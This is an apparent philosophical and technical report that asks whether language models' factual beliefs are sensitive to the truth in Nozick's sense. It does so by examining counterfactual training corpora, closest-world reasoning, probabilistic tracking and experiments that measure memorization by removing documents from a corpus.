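# Counterfactual training corpora and fact editing as tests of whether language models track the truth

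## Sensitivity as a condition on knowledge, and how a language model learns facts

A large language model is a computer program that produces text by predicting how a passage will continue. Developers train it on an enormous collection of writing, and it can then answer many factual questions without looking anything up. People readily say that such a program "knows" that Paris is the capital of France. Some epistemologists, the philosophers who study knowledge, hold that someone knows a fact only if they would not believe it if it were false. They call a belief that meets this condition sensitive. Applying the condition to a language model means asking what the model would say if the facts were different. Researchers have come close to testing this in two main ways, often while pursuing other aims. Some train models on a counterfactual corpus, which is text altered to resemble what people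 would have written if some fact had been different. Others edit a single fact by directly changing the numbers that make up the model.

### Why a true belief can fall short of knowledge

A woman wakes from a nap and looks at a clock that has always been reliable before. It correctly shows 4:30, but it stopped exactly twenty-four hours ago. She has the right time and good reason to trust the clock, yet she does not know what time it is, because she was lucky to look when she did. This version comes from *The Backward Clock, Truth-Tracking, and Safety* (2015), a paper in the *Journal of Philosophy*. *Knowing what knowing is* (Cambridge University Press, 2018) traces the original to Bertrand Russell's *Human Knowledge* (1948).

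The stopped clock challenges the traditional analysis of knowledge as justified true belief, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Analysis of Knowledge*. The woman's belief is true and, on most views, justified, but it is true only by luck. Gettier's *Is Justified True Belief Knowledge?* (1963) made this kind of luck a lasting problem for the field, and many philosophers have since tried to say what the lucky believer lacks.

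The American philosopher Robert Nozick gave his answer in *Philosophical Explanations* (1981). In the shortened text that Nozick (1988) published in *Knowledge and Scepticism*, a person S knows a statement p when four conditions hold:

1. Truth: p is true.
2. Belief: S believes that p.
3. Sensitivity: if p were not true, S would not believe that p.
4. Adherence: if p were true, S would believe that p.

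A belief that meets the last two conditions "tracks the truth", in Nozick's phrase. He called both conditions "sensitivity", but philosophers now reserve the term for the third, as Melchior (2021) explains in *Sensitivity and Inductive Knowledge Revisited*. Goldman (1976) had earlier proposed a similar idea, that a reliable way of forming beliefs must respond differently to incompatible states of the world, as eyesight does to a red object and a yellow one.

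The woman with the stopped clock fails the third condition. If it had been 4:31 when she looked, she would still have believed it was 4:30. Nozick handles a Gettier-type case in the same way. In his example, he has strong evidence that a colleague in his office owns a Ford, and he concludes that someone in the office owns one. The colleague no longer owns a Ford, but a stranger in the room happens to own one. If nobody there owned a Ford, Nozick would still believe that somebody did, because his evidence is about the colleague and would be the same.

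### Closest worlds

"If it had not been 4:30" could describe many situations, including one in which nobody ever invented clocks. Philosophers usually narrow the field by comparing possible worlds, meaning complete ways things might have been, by how closely they resemble the actual one. The closest world in which p is false differs from ours only as much as the falsity of p requires. In the woman's case, she wakes a minute later in that world, in the same room, with the same clock on the wall. If the clock works, it points to 4:31 there and she believes that it is 4:31, so her actual belief was sensitive. If the clock has stopped, it is also stopped in the closest world, because the time can be different without the clock being repaired. She still believes there that it is 4:30, so her actual belief was not sensitive.

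How close a possibility is depends on the believer's surroundings. Nozick discusses a well-known example in which Henry, driving through the countryside, identifies a building as a barn. If the district is full of papier-mâché imitations, Henry doesn't know it is a barn, because if it had not been one, it might well have been an imitation, and he would still have taken it for a barn. If the only imitations are in another country, the closest world without a barn has an empty field or a house there, and Henry may well know, even though his eyesight and evidence are the same. Remote possibilities, such as a scientist feeding him the experience through wires in his brain, don't affect whether he knows, since the condition concerns only what would happen if there were no barn.

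The third condition requires only that the believer would drop the belief if it were false, not that she would replace it with a true one. The 2015 paper on clocks illustrates this with a clock that runs backwards between four and five. At 4:30 it happens to be right. At 4:31 it points to 4:29, so the woman would have believed, falsely, that it was 4:29, but she would not have believed that it was 4:30. Her actual belief therefore counts as sensitive, although it is as lucky as before. The same can happen with a language model. If France had moved its capital to Lyon, a model that answered "Marseille" would have dropped the false belief about Paris without acquiring the true one. An experimenter does well to record both whether the model drops the old answer and whether it gives the correct new one.

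### Adherence, and why the method stays fixed

Nozick means the fourth condition to cover nearby worlds in which p is still true but other details differ, so it can fail even when p is true and S believes it. He borrows a case from the philosopher Gilbert Harman. Newspapers correctly report that a dictator has died, and then every outlet falsely denies it. One man misses all the denials and still believes the original report. His belief meets the third condition, but Nozick is reluctant to call it knowledge, because the man would have given it up if he had read a later edition.

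A different example led Nozick to revise both conditions. A grandmother sees that her grandson is well when he visits. If he were ill, he would stay at home and the family would tell her that he was fine, to spare her the worry. So if he were not well she would still believe that he was, and the third condition, as it stands, denies her knowledge of something she can see with her own eyes. Nozick's remedy was to hold fixed the method by which she forms the belief. Barrington (2020), in *Where Tracking Loses Traction*, sets out the revised conditions. With M standing for the method, they amount to this:

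- Sensitivity: if p were false and S relied on M to settle the question, M would not lead S to believe p.
- Adherence: if p were true and S relied on M to settle the question, M would lead S to believe p.

She forms her belief by looking at him. If he had been ill and she had looked, she would have seen it. The family's lie would have led her to the same belief by a method she did not use, so it should not count against her actual method.

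The revision has a price, because somebody must now say what the method was. Barrington lists candidates for the grandmother that run from "eyesight" to "looking at family members at 11:20 am on a Thursday", and he finds no principle in Nozick for choosing among them. The choice can settle the verdict. If the method is "watching Grandson zipping around", then by stipulation he zips around in every world one may consider, including worlds in which he is ill, and no amount of watching could reveal the illness. A method described that narrowly freezes the evidence and makes every belief insensitive. (For a language model, much will depend on whether the method is one run of a finished program or includes the training that produced it.)

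Philosophers still dispute whether knowledge requires sensitivity. Becker and Black, who are both sympathetic to the condition, concede in *The resilience of sensitivity* that critics have attacked it from almost every angle for at least thirty years. One can still ask whether a belief is sensitive without settling that dispute. Barrington explains the idea behind the condition by quoting Sherrilyn Roush, who has her own tracking theory and describes the state of the world as the independent variable and beliefs as the dependent ones. These terms suggest an experiment in which one varies the state of the world and observes whether beliefs change with it.

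### How a model comes to say "Paris"

A language model consists of a fixed arrangement of arithmetic operations and a set of adjustable numbers called weights, of which large models have billions. Before training, the weights are random and the output is gibberish. The developers assemble a corpus, a body of text that may include web pages, books and computer code, and cut it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model takes the opening of a passage and computes a probability for every token that could come next. The training procedure then adjusts the weights slightly to make the actual next token more probable.

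Suppose a page in the corpus contains the sentence "The capital of France is Paris". After the first five words the half-trained program gives "Paris" a probability of 0.02. The usual measure of error, the loss, is the negative logarithm of the probability that the program gave to the actual next token, here −ln 0.02, or about 3.9. At a probability of 0.9 the loss would be about 0.1. Over the whole corpus, training searches for weights θ that make the total loss small:

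L(θ) = − Σ ln P_θ(token t | all earlier tokens in the passage)

The only inputs to this sum are the weights and the text. At no point does the procedure check a forecast against France.

Training on one sentence that says Paris is the capital of France changes a model's weights very little, but the fact appears in many encyclopedia entries, news reports and school quizzes, and the small changes add up. Training favors any change that lowers the loss, and different kinds of change can lower it. The weights may come to encode the relation between countries and their capitals, or only the surface regularity that "Paris" often appears near "France". A surface regularity is a pattern in the wording that can produce an answer even if the model hasn't encoded the relation. On a single prompt about the capital of France, both models would give the same answer.

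This first, long stage is called pretraining. When it ends, the model keeps its weights but no longer has access to the corpus, although it may be able to reproduce some passages word for word. Given "The capital of France is", it again computes probabilities for the next token. It might assign most of the probability to "Paris" and the rest to continuations such as "a" or "located". The surrounding software either takes the most probable token or draws one at random according to the probabilities, adds it to the text, and repeats the step.

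After pretraining, a model does little except continue text. It may follow a question with three more questions, as an exam paper would. Developers therefore fine-tune the model, which means training it further on a smaller, more selective body of material, such as questions paired with good answers. They often add a stage in which the model generates several replies and training raises the probability of those that human or automated judges prefer. Most of this work shapes how the model responds, but fine-tuning alters weights that also encode facts, so it can change the factual statements the model produces. Some experimenters use it for that purpose.

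A closed-book answer is one that a model gives from its weights alone, without a search engine or supplied documents. Many products now let a model search the web, and such a model could learn of a change of capital from that day's news. This discussion concerns closed-book answers, because all the information about France that the model uses in them comes from training.

### What it means for a model to believe something

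Nozick's second condition is belief, and whether language models have beliefs is disputed. Researchers often ask a model to fill in a blank, such as "The capital of Germany is __", and credit it with the fact if it supplies the right word. Fierro, Dhar and colleagues (2024) object in *Defining Knowledge* that one such success shows little. A model may complete that sentence with "Berlin" and then offer "Hamburg" when the wording changes to "The city which is the capital of Germany is called". They distinguish two stricter notions of belief. On the first, a model believes p when it assigns p high confidence relative to the alternatives. The comparison is needed because a model may give fairly high probability to almost any grammatical sentence. The second also requires the model to believe everything that follows from p and nothing that contradicts it.

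The second notion is too strict, since nobody believes every consequence of the axioms of arithmetic, and a standard that no person meets is a poor one for a program. The first is too weak, because high confidence on a single prompt could rest on a surface regularity. This report uses a sense between the two, in which a model believes p when it has a stable disposition to assert p and to reason from it. "Stable" means that the model still asserts p when the prompt is reworded or the surrounding conversation changes topic. "Reason from it" means that the model also gets related questions right, for instance by saying that a traveller bound for the French capital should book a train to Paris. Such a disposition comes in degrees. It implies nothing about whether the model has experiences or inner conviction, and a reader who dislikes the word "believes" can substitute the longer phrase.

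With belief understood in that sense, a model meets the third condition when it would not say p if p were false.

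## Why a world in which the fact is false is a world with different training text

Nobody can move the French capital to Lyon to see whether a language model changes its answer. Researchers can, however, change the text on which they train a model. Whether doing so tests sensitivity depends on an argument in five steps:

1. A closed-book answer depends on the world only through the training data.
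2. In the closest world where p is false, people would have written different things about p.
3. The method to hold fixed is the training procedure, not the finished weights.
4. So the belief that p is sensitive if the same procedure, applied to that other world's text, would yield a model that does not say p.
5. Experimenters can approximate that text.

The fourth step follows from the first three, but those need defending. The claims about what people would have written, and about how well experimenters can imitate it, hold only for some facts.

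### The route from the world to the answer

A fact about Paris can affect a closed-book answer only by first affecting something in the training data. Reynolds (2026), in *Grounding Without Corrective Control*, draws this as a causal diagram. Past events shape what people record and correct, some of those records become training text, and the text shapes the model. Once training ends, no path leads from a new change in the world to the output. (Reynolds uses "truth-tracking" in a looser sense than Nozick's, but the diagram does not depend on that.)

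"Training data" here includes the feedback a model is trained on as well as text. If the Eiffel Tower stood in Rome, the people who rate a model's replies would mark down a reply that put it in Paris. Some developers also train models against automatic checkers, such as software tests or programs that verify proofs. Reynolds points out that such a checker can catch a mismatch between the output and an independent target throughout training. A complete counterfactual would change the ratings and the checkers' verdicts along with the web pages. But a model probably learns the location of a famous building mostly from ordinary text, so an experimenter who alters only the text leaves out little.

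The prompt can also contain information about the fact being tested. Only someone in a world where the Eiffel Tower is in Rome would ask "How do I walk from the Colosseum to the Eiffel Tower?", so the question reveals where the tower is. For a fair comparison, models trained on the two bodies of text should be given the same neutral question.

Telling a finished model to suppose that the Eiffel Tower is in Rome may take less work than training a model on different text, but it only tests how the finished model reasons from a supposition. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) analyzes prompts in roughly this way: a prompt selects a world in which those words appeared, and the model continues the text from there. On that account, a user can reach a state of the world only through observations that imply it. For example, news of buried treasure being dug up in Toronto tomorrow would imply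 that the treasure was already there yesterday. But a person can reason well from the supposition that the tower is in Rome while believing, with or without good grounds, that it is in Paris. The sensitivity condition concerns whether the person would have held that belief if the tower had been elsewhere.

### How much of the text would change

"If the Eiffel Tower were in Rome" leaves much unspecified. In *Counterfactual Dependence and Time's Arrow*, the American philosopher David Lewis (1979) accepts that all such conditionals are vague and describes how people usually resolve the vagueness. They keep the actual past until shortly before the time in question, make the smallest change that brings about the supposition, and let events continue under the actual laws of nature. A short transition must come before the supposed event. For example, a match lying a foot from the striking surface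 would have to travel that foot before anyone could strike it.

This is the non-backtracking reading, so called because it doesn't revise the past to explain the supposed change. Lewis illustrates the alternative with two friends, Jim and Jack, who quarrelled yesterday. Jack is still furious, so if Jim asked him for help today, Jack would refuse. But Jim is proud and would never ask after such a quarrel, so one might conclude that if he did ask, there would have to have been no quarrel, and Jack would help. Lewis allows this second line of reasoning in special contexts, but says that people soon return to the first.

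Lewis's recipe requires a date, but the supposition about the tower doesn't specify one. Lewis acknowledges that his recipe covers only suppositions about particular times, and that "If kangaroos had no tails" isn't one of them. The choice of date greatly affects what the training text would contain.

Suppose engineers moved the Eiffel Tower to Rome last month. Almost everything written about it would stay the same, and would have been true when people wrote it. The only new text would be a few weeks of news, travel advice and jokes. A model trained on all of this text would say the tower is in Rome only if training had given the latest reports more influence than a century of older ones.

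Suppose instead that the builders had put up the Eiffel Tower in Rome in 1889. Text from before the project would stay the same, but later guidebooks, postcards, film scripts and hotel advertisements would be different, and that year's Paris world's fair would have some other centerpiece. On a backtracking reading, we would also have to explain why a French firm was building in Rome. We would conclude that Italy must have hosted the fair, and end up rewriting Italian politics in the 1880s.

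The 1889 version, without backtracking, seems the right one for testing whether a model's belief about the tower is sensitive, because that belief rests on reports of where the tower has always stood. The version in which the tower moved last month instead tests how training weighs new reports against old ones.

An objector might say that the closest world is one in which the tower is in Rome and every book still says Paris, because that world's libraries would look just like ours. Lewis answers an objection of the same form. Suppose it is true that if President Nixon had pressed the nuclear button there would have been a holocaust. The logician Kit Fine pointed out that a world in which the signal fizzled on its way to the rockets looks much more like ours than a world in ruins does. Lewis replies with a ranking of what counts towards closeness:

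1. Most important is to avoid large, widespread and varied violations of the laws of nature.
2. Next comes making the region of exact match with the actual world as large as possible.
3. Then comes avoiding small, local violations.
4. Approximate resemblance counts for little or nothing, even in matters that people care about greatly.

If the signal fizzles, the resulting world resembles ours only approximately, because Nixon's fingerprints are still on the button, the click is on tape and the wire is slightly warm. Removing every trace would take a separate small miracle for each. A world where the Eiffel Tower is in Rome but the literature is unchanged has much the same problem. Thousands of writers, surveyors and postcard printers, working independently for over a century, would all have to make the same mistake, and the resemblance this achieved would carry almost no weight. So, at least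 for the Eiffel Tower, a world in which the fact is false has different text.

Philosophers have disputed Lewis's ranking of possible worlds by similarity. *Statistical Mechanics and the Asymmetry of Counterfactual Dependence* (2000) argues that in many ordinary cases the ranking does not yield the result that later events depend on earlier ones but not the reverse. That is a problem for Lewis's explanation of why we usually read counterfactuals this way. The argument about training text relies only on the usual reading, not on his explanation of it.

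An experimenter trying to imitate the text that would have been written since 1889 if the Eiffel Tower had been built in Rome can make two opposite mistakes. She might replace "Paris" with "Rome" only in sentences that name the tower, and leave in a novelist's description of the Seine from its upper platform. The corpus would then contradict itself, and a model that still answered "Paris" might be weighing the leftover evidence correctly. Or she might replace "Paris" with "Rome" everywhere. That would also move the Louvre, the Seine and the French parliament to Rome, and the model would arguably have learned only a new name for Paris.

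### Facts that writers miss or would misreport

Lewis holds that whatever happens leaves widespread traces, most of them too faint or scattered to read. A corpus contains only the traces someone wrote down. Nobody recorded how many pigeons sat on the tower at noon on 3 March 1911, so the text would be the same whatever the number was. If a model answers "forty-one" and happens to be right, its answer is insensitive, which seems the right way to classify a guess.

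Other unrecorded facts pose a problem for the sensitivity test. According to Melchior, a belief based on induction is insensitive if the smallest change that would make it false leaves the evidence as it was, and sensitive otherwise. He discusses a case from the philosopher Ernest Sosa in which a man drops a bag of rubbish down a chute and believes, a few minutes later, that it is in the basement. He would believe this even if the bag had snagged on the way down, so his belief is insensitive, yet most people would say he knows. A model has many beliefs like this. It may say that a certain bakery is open because a directory listed it shortly before training ended. The model would have said the same if the bakery had shut the next morning, before anybody wrote about it. Melchior considers such cases a serious difficulty for the view that knowledge requires sensitivity, and they are a reason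 not to treat insensitive beliefs as worthless.

Predictions are harder still, because the text comes before the event. Barrington considers someone who sees a flash of lightning and concludes that thunder is on its way. On the non-backtracking reading, we keep the lightning and remove the thunder, and the person still expects thunder. The belief counts as sensitive only if we backtrack and remove the lightning too. The same applies to a model that says there will be a solar eclipse on a certain day next year. If we keep the past fixed and remove only the eclipse, every almanac still predicts it, whereas if we let the past vary, the orbits would have been different and astronomers would have printed another date. The two readings correspond to different questions, so no training experiment can decide between them, and a researcher who tests a model on predictions should say which one the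 altered text is meant to represent.

Writers would assert some facts whether or not they were true. Suppose a dictator's official biography correctly says that he was born in a poor mountain village. His propaganda office would have published the same story if he had been born in a palace. A model that faithfully follows the biography gives a true answer, but the answer is insensitive to the fact because the biography is. Reynolds observes that dense propaganda can leave statistical traces as persistent as those of a scientific literature. On this view, a model needs to inherit the effect of corrections that people made by checking against the facts, and those corrections must also survive the selection of training data.

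Nozick could set aside the lie the family would have told the grandmother if her grandson had been ill, because she had seen for herself that he was well. A closed-book model relies entirely on testimony, as people often do, so what its sources would have said if the facts had been different is part of its method.

### Whether the method includes training

One objection is that differences in training text are irrelevant here. A finished model's weights and a fixed prompt determine its output probabilities, which are the same whether the Eiffel Tower is in Paris or Rome. If the method is "run these weights", no closed-book answer could vary with the world, so every such answer is insensitive.

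This looks like the mistake of describing the grandmother's method as "watching Grandson zipping around", but the objector has a better case. That would be a contrived way to describe looking at someone, whereas a file of weights is an ordinary object that people download and run, so it seems natural to define the method by that file.

If we hold a model's weights fixed when we test whether its answers are sensitive to the truth, human memory fails the test too. A retired geography teacher recalls the capital of France without checking. If the state of her brain were held fixed, she would say "Paris" wherever the capital was. If we conclude that remembered facts are never sensitive, the condition no longer separates a well-founded answer from a lucky guess, which was its purpose.

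A rule from Sherrilyn Roush's version of tracking gives a more principled reason to include training. Roush (2012) argues in *Sensitivity and Closure* that when we suppose p is false, we should let something vary if p's falsity affects it more than it affects p's falsity, because a believer should pick up on the difference that p makes to the world. The tower's location affects guidebooks far more than they affect its location, so the text should vary, and so should the weights, which depend on the text. The rule gives the opposite result for the few facts that writing itself brings about, such as a person's fame.

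The objector could reply by quoting Roush, who says that counterfactual conditions concern how a subject is now disposed to believe and don't require any particular history. A finished model is disposed to respond to prompts, not to buildings. But Roush also averages over scenarios in which p is false, and those scenarios include the model's training history, in which developers used different text.

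The objection still holds for changes that happen after the training text was written. "If the capital had been Lyon" and "if the capital moves to Lyon tomorrow" are different suppositions, and the weights are fixed under the second. Reynolds marks the difference by distinguishing a constraint that a model inherits from past corrections from a live one, which could still respond to a new discrepancy. A closed-book answer can be sensitive to how things stood when people were writing the training text, but not to anything that has changed since.

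Including training raises two further problems. First, Nozick's condition concerns what one subject S would believe, and it isn't obvious that a model retrained on other text is the same subject, so it seems best to apply the condition to whatever the procedure produces. Second, one could no longer determine whether a model is sensitive by inspecting its weights. Two identical files could differ in sensitivity if one came from training on encyclopedias and the other from a procedure that would have produced "Paris" whatever the encyclopedias contained.

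### From fact to text, and from text to answer

The procedure itself involves chance. Two training runs on the same text, from different random starting weights, may give models that disagree. The writers of a world with a Roman tower might also have produced any number of different corpora. A single verdict about the closest world is too coarse for this, and Roush offers a version of tracking in probabilities:

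- Sensitivity: P(S does not believe p | p is false) is at least s.
- Adherence: P(S believes p | p is true) is at least t.

The thresholds s and t reflect how much the person judging the case minds each kind of error. On her view, tracking p in this way is enough to know p, though a person can also know things by inferring them from what they track.

Using probabilities also changes which possibilities count. Roush imagines a freak cosmic ray that vaporizes a tree and then sits in its place, looking exactly like a tree. That world differs only minutely from ours, and less than one in which landscapers hauled the tree away. But only the landscapers matter to whether someone looking at the tree knows it is there, because the cosmic ray is so improbable. Similarly, a world in which a tower is in Rome but every writer misplaces it by coincidence should hardly count, however similar its libraries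 are to ours.

For a language model, the probability that matters is a sum over the corpora c that people might have written:

P(says p | p false) = Σ_c P(c | p false) × P(says p | c)

The first factor describes how the fact affects what writers produce, and the second describes how training on that text affects the model's answer. The formula is the law of total probability plus the assumption that the model depends on the world only through its training data, so once the corpus is given, the fact makes no further difference to the answer.

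A constructed example shows how the links combine. Suppose that if p were false, writers would get it right with probability 0.9, and a model trained on their corrected text would still say p 5% of the time. With probability 0.1 the text would assert p anyway, and a model trained on it would say p 95% of the time. Then:

0.9 × 0.05 + 0.1 × 0.95 = 0.045 + 0.095 = 0.14

An experimenter who trains models only on corrected text finds a 0.05 chance that the model still says p. That figure is accurate for the second link, but the full chance that the model would say p if p were false is 0.14, nearly three times as high. Roush used a threshold of 0.95 in her book *Tracking Truth*. In the experiment, the model's chance of not saying p is exactly at that threshold, but the full chance is 0.86, well below it.

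Better training can't close the gap. A model that never said p after training on corrected text would still score 0.095, all of it due to the writers. With the same laboratory result of 0.05, the total would be 0.5 if writers corrected themselves only half the time, and about 0.06 if they did so 99% of the time. Measuring how often writers correct themselves would require studying how newspapers and reference works treat facts that do change, because no training run can measure it. For the location of a monument, the first link, from the fact to the text, is presumably close to perfect, so the laboratory figure is nearly the same as the total. For a dictator's birthplace, the laboratory figure is almost no evidence about sensitivity to the fact.

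A model can also get a low score by answering "I don't know" to everything, since it then never says p when p is false. Only the adherence condition rules out such a model, so an experiment needs a second group of models trained in the same way on the original text.

Arló-Costa (2006), reviewing *Tracking Truth*, objects that the book never settles whose probabilities these are. He also argues that conditional probability has a different logic from Nozick's conditionals, so that Roush is in effect analyzing something different. For example, someone who now *learned* that the Eiffel Tower is in Rome would still know what the books say and would conclude that they are wrong, whereas someone who *supposes* that it had been in Rome concludes that the books would have been different. P(c | p false) has to be read in the second way. Otherwise the actual corpus gets nearly all the probability and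 the model looks insensitive to the fact. Roush's rule about what may vary is meant to ensure this reading, but it relies on judgments about what affects what, which are close to the counterfactual judgments that the probabilities were supposed to replace. The formula is still useful for keeping the two links apart, but it does not eliminate the counterfactual.

### Facts that could not have been false

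Seven times eight is 56 in every possible world, so the formula's condition has probability zero and the formula has no value. Under the standard logic of counterfactuals, any conditional with an impossible antecedent is true, so everyone who believes that 7 × 8 = 56 believes it sensitively, even someone who drew the number from a hat.

In *Saving Sensitivity*, Topey suggests a way round this problem for people who ask whether their own beliefs are right only by luck. They should consider the worlds they can't rule out by reasoning alone, some of which may be impossible. This works better for an unproved conjecture than for a multiplication table. Roush instead treats knowing that one claim implies another as a disposition to accept the second when accepting the first, and to give up the first when giving up the second. An experimenter can test for this without impossible worlds by checking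 whether a model that gives 56 for 7 × 8 also gives 56 for the number of days in eight weeks.

A developer can also write a corpus in which 7 × 8 = 54 throughout, and researchers have trained models on false mathematics. Such a corpus could exist, but only in a world where the product is still 56 and the writers are mistaken or use the numerals differently. The result should therefore be scored in the opposite way from the tower example. A model that moves the tower to Rome when the text does is behaving as a sensitive believer would, but a model that switches to 54 has followed the text away from the truth. A model that kept to 56 because the rest of the arithmetic in the corpus supports it would have done better.

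### What three kinds of model would do

Whether a model follows an altered sentence or the text around it depends on how it produces the answer. It might recite a memorized passage, rely on co-occurrence (how often two names appear near each other), or draw on an integrated belief that it also uses to answer related questions. A single model could do each of these for different facts.

The predictions below are inferred from those descriptions, not measured. They assume that developers alter only the documents that state outright where the tower is. A model may then still output "Paris" for a good reason, because the remaining documents imply the answer, or for a bad one, because they merely repeat the two names together. Asking related questions, such as which river flows past the tower, helps distinguish the two cases.

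| How the model arrives at "Paris" | Developers remove the documents that state it | Developers rewrite those documents to say "Rome" | Developers add an equal number of documents that say "Rome" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verbatim recall | It loses the answer once every copy of the memorized passage is gone. | It says "Rome" when the prompt resembles a rewritten passage. Rewordings and related questions bring no consistent change. | It gives whichever version the wording of the prompt resembles more closely. |
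| Co-occurrence | It keeps the answer as long as other text, such as hotel advertisements, mentions the tower near "Paris". | It switches only if the rewriting changes which city's name appears more often near the tower's. Answers about the river or the local language may not follow. | Its answers divide roughly as the names do, whatever the quality of the sources. |
| Integrated belief | It keeps the answer if the remaining text implies it, and loses it otherwise. | It switches if the new claim outweighs the remaining evidence, and related answers switch too. Otherwise it keeps "Paris" throughout. | It favors the version that fits the rest of the corpus, and does so under different wordings. |

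## Removing documents: counterfactual memorization

Removing documents is the simplest of these changes to a corpus, and the best-known measure of its effect came from research on privacy. Language models can recite parts of their training text, including personal details such as phone numbers. But much of what they recite is stock phrasing or public knowledge that appears in many documents. *Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models* (Zhang, Ippolito and colleagues, 2021) introduced a measure meant to pick out the rare material. It compares how well models predict a document when they have been trained on it and when they have not.

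### Models with and without the document

They define the counterfactual memorization of a training document x as a difference between two averages:

mem(x) = E[M(A(S), x), where S contains x] − E[M(A(S′), x), where S′ does not contain x]

S and S′ are random subsets of the whole collection, A is the training procedure, and A(S) is the model it produces from S. M measures how well that model does on document x. Zhang and colleagues used the share of tokens in x that the model predicts correctly from the preceding tokens. E is the average over the random choice of subset and the randomness of training. A score of 0.6 means that having x in the training set raises accuracy on x by 60 percentage points.

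The obvious way to estimate this would be to train two models whose training sets differ only in x. But the random variation between two training runs would drown out the effect of one document, and every document would need its own pair of models. The researchers did the following instead:

1. Draw a random subset containing a fixed fraction of the documents, and train a model on it.
2. Repeat this with fresh subsets to get a large pool of models.
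3. For a given document, sort the models into an IN group, which trained on it, and an OUT group, which did not.
4. Average the performance on that document within each group, and subtract the OUT average from the IN average.

The same pool of models can be used for every document, because only the sorting into IN and OUT models changes. Zhang and colleagues trained 400 models on each of three collections: news articles (RealNews), general web pages (C4) and English Wikipedia (Wiki40B). They kept about the first 2.1 million documents of each collection and trained each model on a random quarter of them, so a typical document had about 100 IN models and 300 OUT models. To check that 400 models were enough, they ranked the documents using separate groups of models and compared the rankings. The rankings already agreed closely when each group had 96 models. The models were small, with about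 112 million weights, and were trained on the same text 60 times. They found that memorization grew with repetition, and developers of large models repeat their training text far less.

Unusual texts scored highest in RealNews, such as an article in all capitals (0.65), a recipe for pork soup (0.58) and a page that mixed English with Arabic (0.58). Reports of particular events scored lower, such as one about a Texas school that withdrew a student's suspension (0.28). Notices of new stock options, which differed little except in the company and the prices, scored under 0.04. The hardest documents also scored low because even the IN models predicted them badly, so a low score did not always mean that a text was commonplace.

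The same pool of models can be used to measure how one document affects the prediction of another. Counterfactual influence, written infl(x ⇒ x′), compares the IN and OUT groups for x by their performance on a different text x′. Memorization is then a document's influence on itself. In RealNews, the strongest influence on articles outside the training set came from near-copies. One article had an influence of 0.378 on an identical text at a slightly different web address. The influence was 0.067 for two reports of the same ice hockey game with slightly different wording, and 0.036 for two reports of the same turkey recall. Zhang and colleagues suspected that more capable models would show strong influence between documents that share information but no wording. In the models they tested, strong influence mostly occurred between texts with shared wording, so it is weak evidence of whether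 a model had learned the fact that two reports had in common.

### A fact that a thousand documents state

Suppose M is the probability of answering a factual question correctly, and only one document in a corpus gives a minor poet's birthplace. Models trained with that document name the birthplace correctly with probability 0.80. Models trained without it do so with probability 0.10, perhaps by guessing from the poet's name. The document's score is 0.80 − 0.10 = 0.70.

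Now suppose that a thousand documents say that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris. Models answer correctly with probability 0.95 with or without any one of these documents in their training set, so each document scores 0.95 − 0.95 = 0. But each is dispensable only because the others are there, and removing all thousand might leave models unable to answer correctly.

Training on random subsets doesn't solve this problem. If each model trains on a quarter of the corpus, it misses any one document with probability 0.75, and all of k documents with probability 0.75ᵏ. Out of 400 models, about 23 would miss all of ten documents, and only about one would miss all of twenty. If a thousand pages are about the Eiffel Tower, the chance that a given model misses them all is around 1 in 10¹²⁵, and the OUT models for any one page would each have trained on about 250 of the others.

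Zhang and colleagues see this as an advantage, because their measure is meant to filter out general knowledge, such as the fact that Paris is a city in France. But it also means that a score of zero shows only that no single document made a difference. The model's belief could still be sensitive to the text as a whole, and to the truth.

Meeus, Shilov and colleagues (2025), in *Counterfactual Influence as a Distributional Quantity*, observed the same effect on a small scale. They trained 1,000 versions of a model with 1.3 billion weights on random halves of a set of questions and answers. Most of the records were unique, but some came in groups of five whose answers differed by a token or two. They measured a record's influence on itself by how much training on it reduced the model's loss on it. The average reduction was 1.41 for unique records and only 0.50 for records with near-duplicates.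 Yet the models reproduced the answers with near-duplicates far more closely, scoring 0.36 on a standard measure of text overlap, compared with 0.07 for unique answers. The records that appeared less memorized by their self-influence were therefore easier to extract.

To measure the effect of removing all thousand documents, someone has to remove them and retrain the model. Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022) came close to this in *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*. They had found that the accuracy of BLOOM, a 176-billion-parameter model, rose from 25% to over 55% on trivia questions as the number of relevant documents went from ten to ten thousand. They counted a document as relevant if it mentioned both the subject of the question and the answer, such as Dante and Florence for a question about Dante's birthplace. To test whether the documents caused the difference,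 they grouped questions by number of relevant documents, took 100 questions from each group, and deleted every document relevant to those questions from C4, about 30% of the corpus. They then trained a 4.8-billion-parameter model on the remainder and compared it with one trained on the full corpus.

The retrained model did much worse than the original on questions that had many relevant documents before the removal. Both models did badly on questions that had few, so accuracy there couldn't fall much. The retrained model also had 30% less training, which made it slightly worse overall. To address this, the researchers looked only at questions whose documents they had removed, but that doesn't separate the effect of the removal from the effect of less training. Comparing these with questions whose documents they had kept would have helped more.

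Even if the missing documents caused the whole drop, we can't infer from it what the first model had learned from them. When the researchers checked 300 of the relevant documents by hand, only 33% contained enough to answer the question, and another 27% contained something useful. Deleting every page that names both Dante and Florence removes statements that he was born there, but also pages where the two names merely appear together. A model would therefore lose its answer whether it had learned where Dante was born or only that the two names often appear together.

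A model can also reproduce text after its sources have been removed from the corpus. In *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*, Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025) collected passages that a model could complete word for word, removed from its corpus every sequence that shared a run of tokens with them, and trained a new model from scratch. The new model still completed some of the passages exactly. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025) repeats the test on a model with about a billion weights and reports that, after 1,000 memorized sequences were removed, the retrained model could still complete a significant fraction of them. Boilerplate is easy to complete from similar boilerplate. Models can recall facts in a similar way. In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) cite work in which models recalled facts although no training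 document mentioned both names in the fact, apparently from related facts or because the answer was common.

### A world where nobody wrote about it

If researchers removed every document that places the Eiffel Tower in Paris and the retrained model stopped saying "Paris", they would have shown that the answer depended on those documents. But the resulting corpus matches a world in which the tower may well stand in Paris and nobody has written that it does. If the tower stood in Rome, people would have written about it just as much and said it was in Rome.

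In that case, a corpus that never mentions the tower's location would be so improbable that it has almost no weight in the earlier formula. We therefore learn almost nothing about sensitivity from how a model behaves after training on it.

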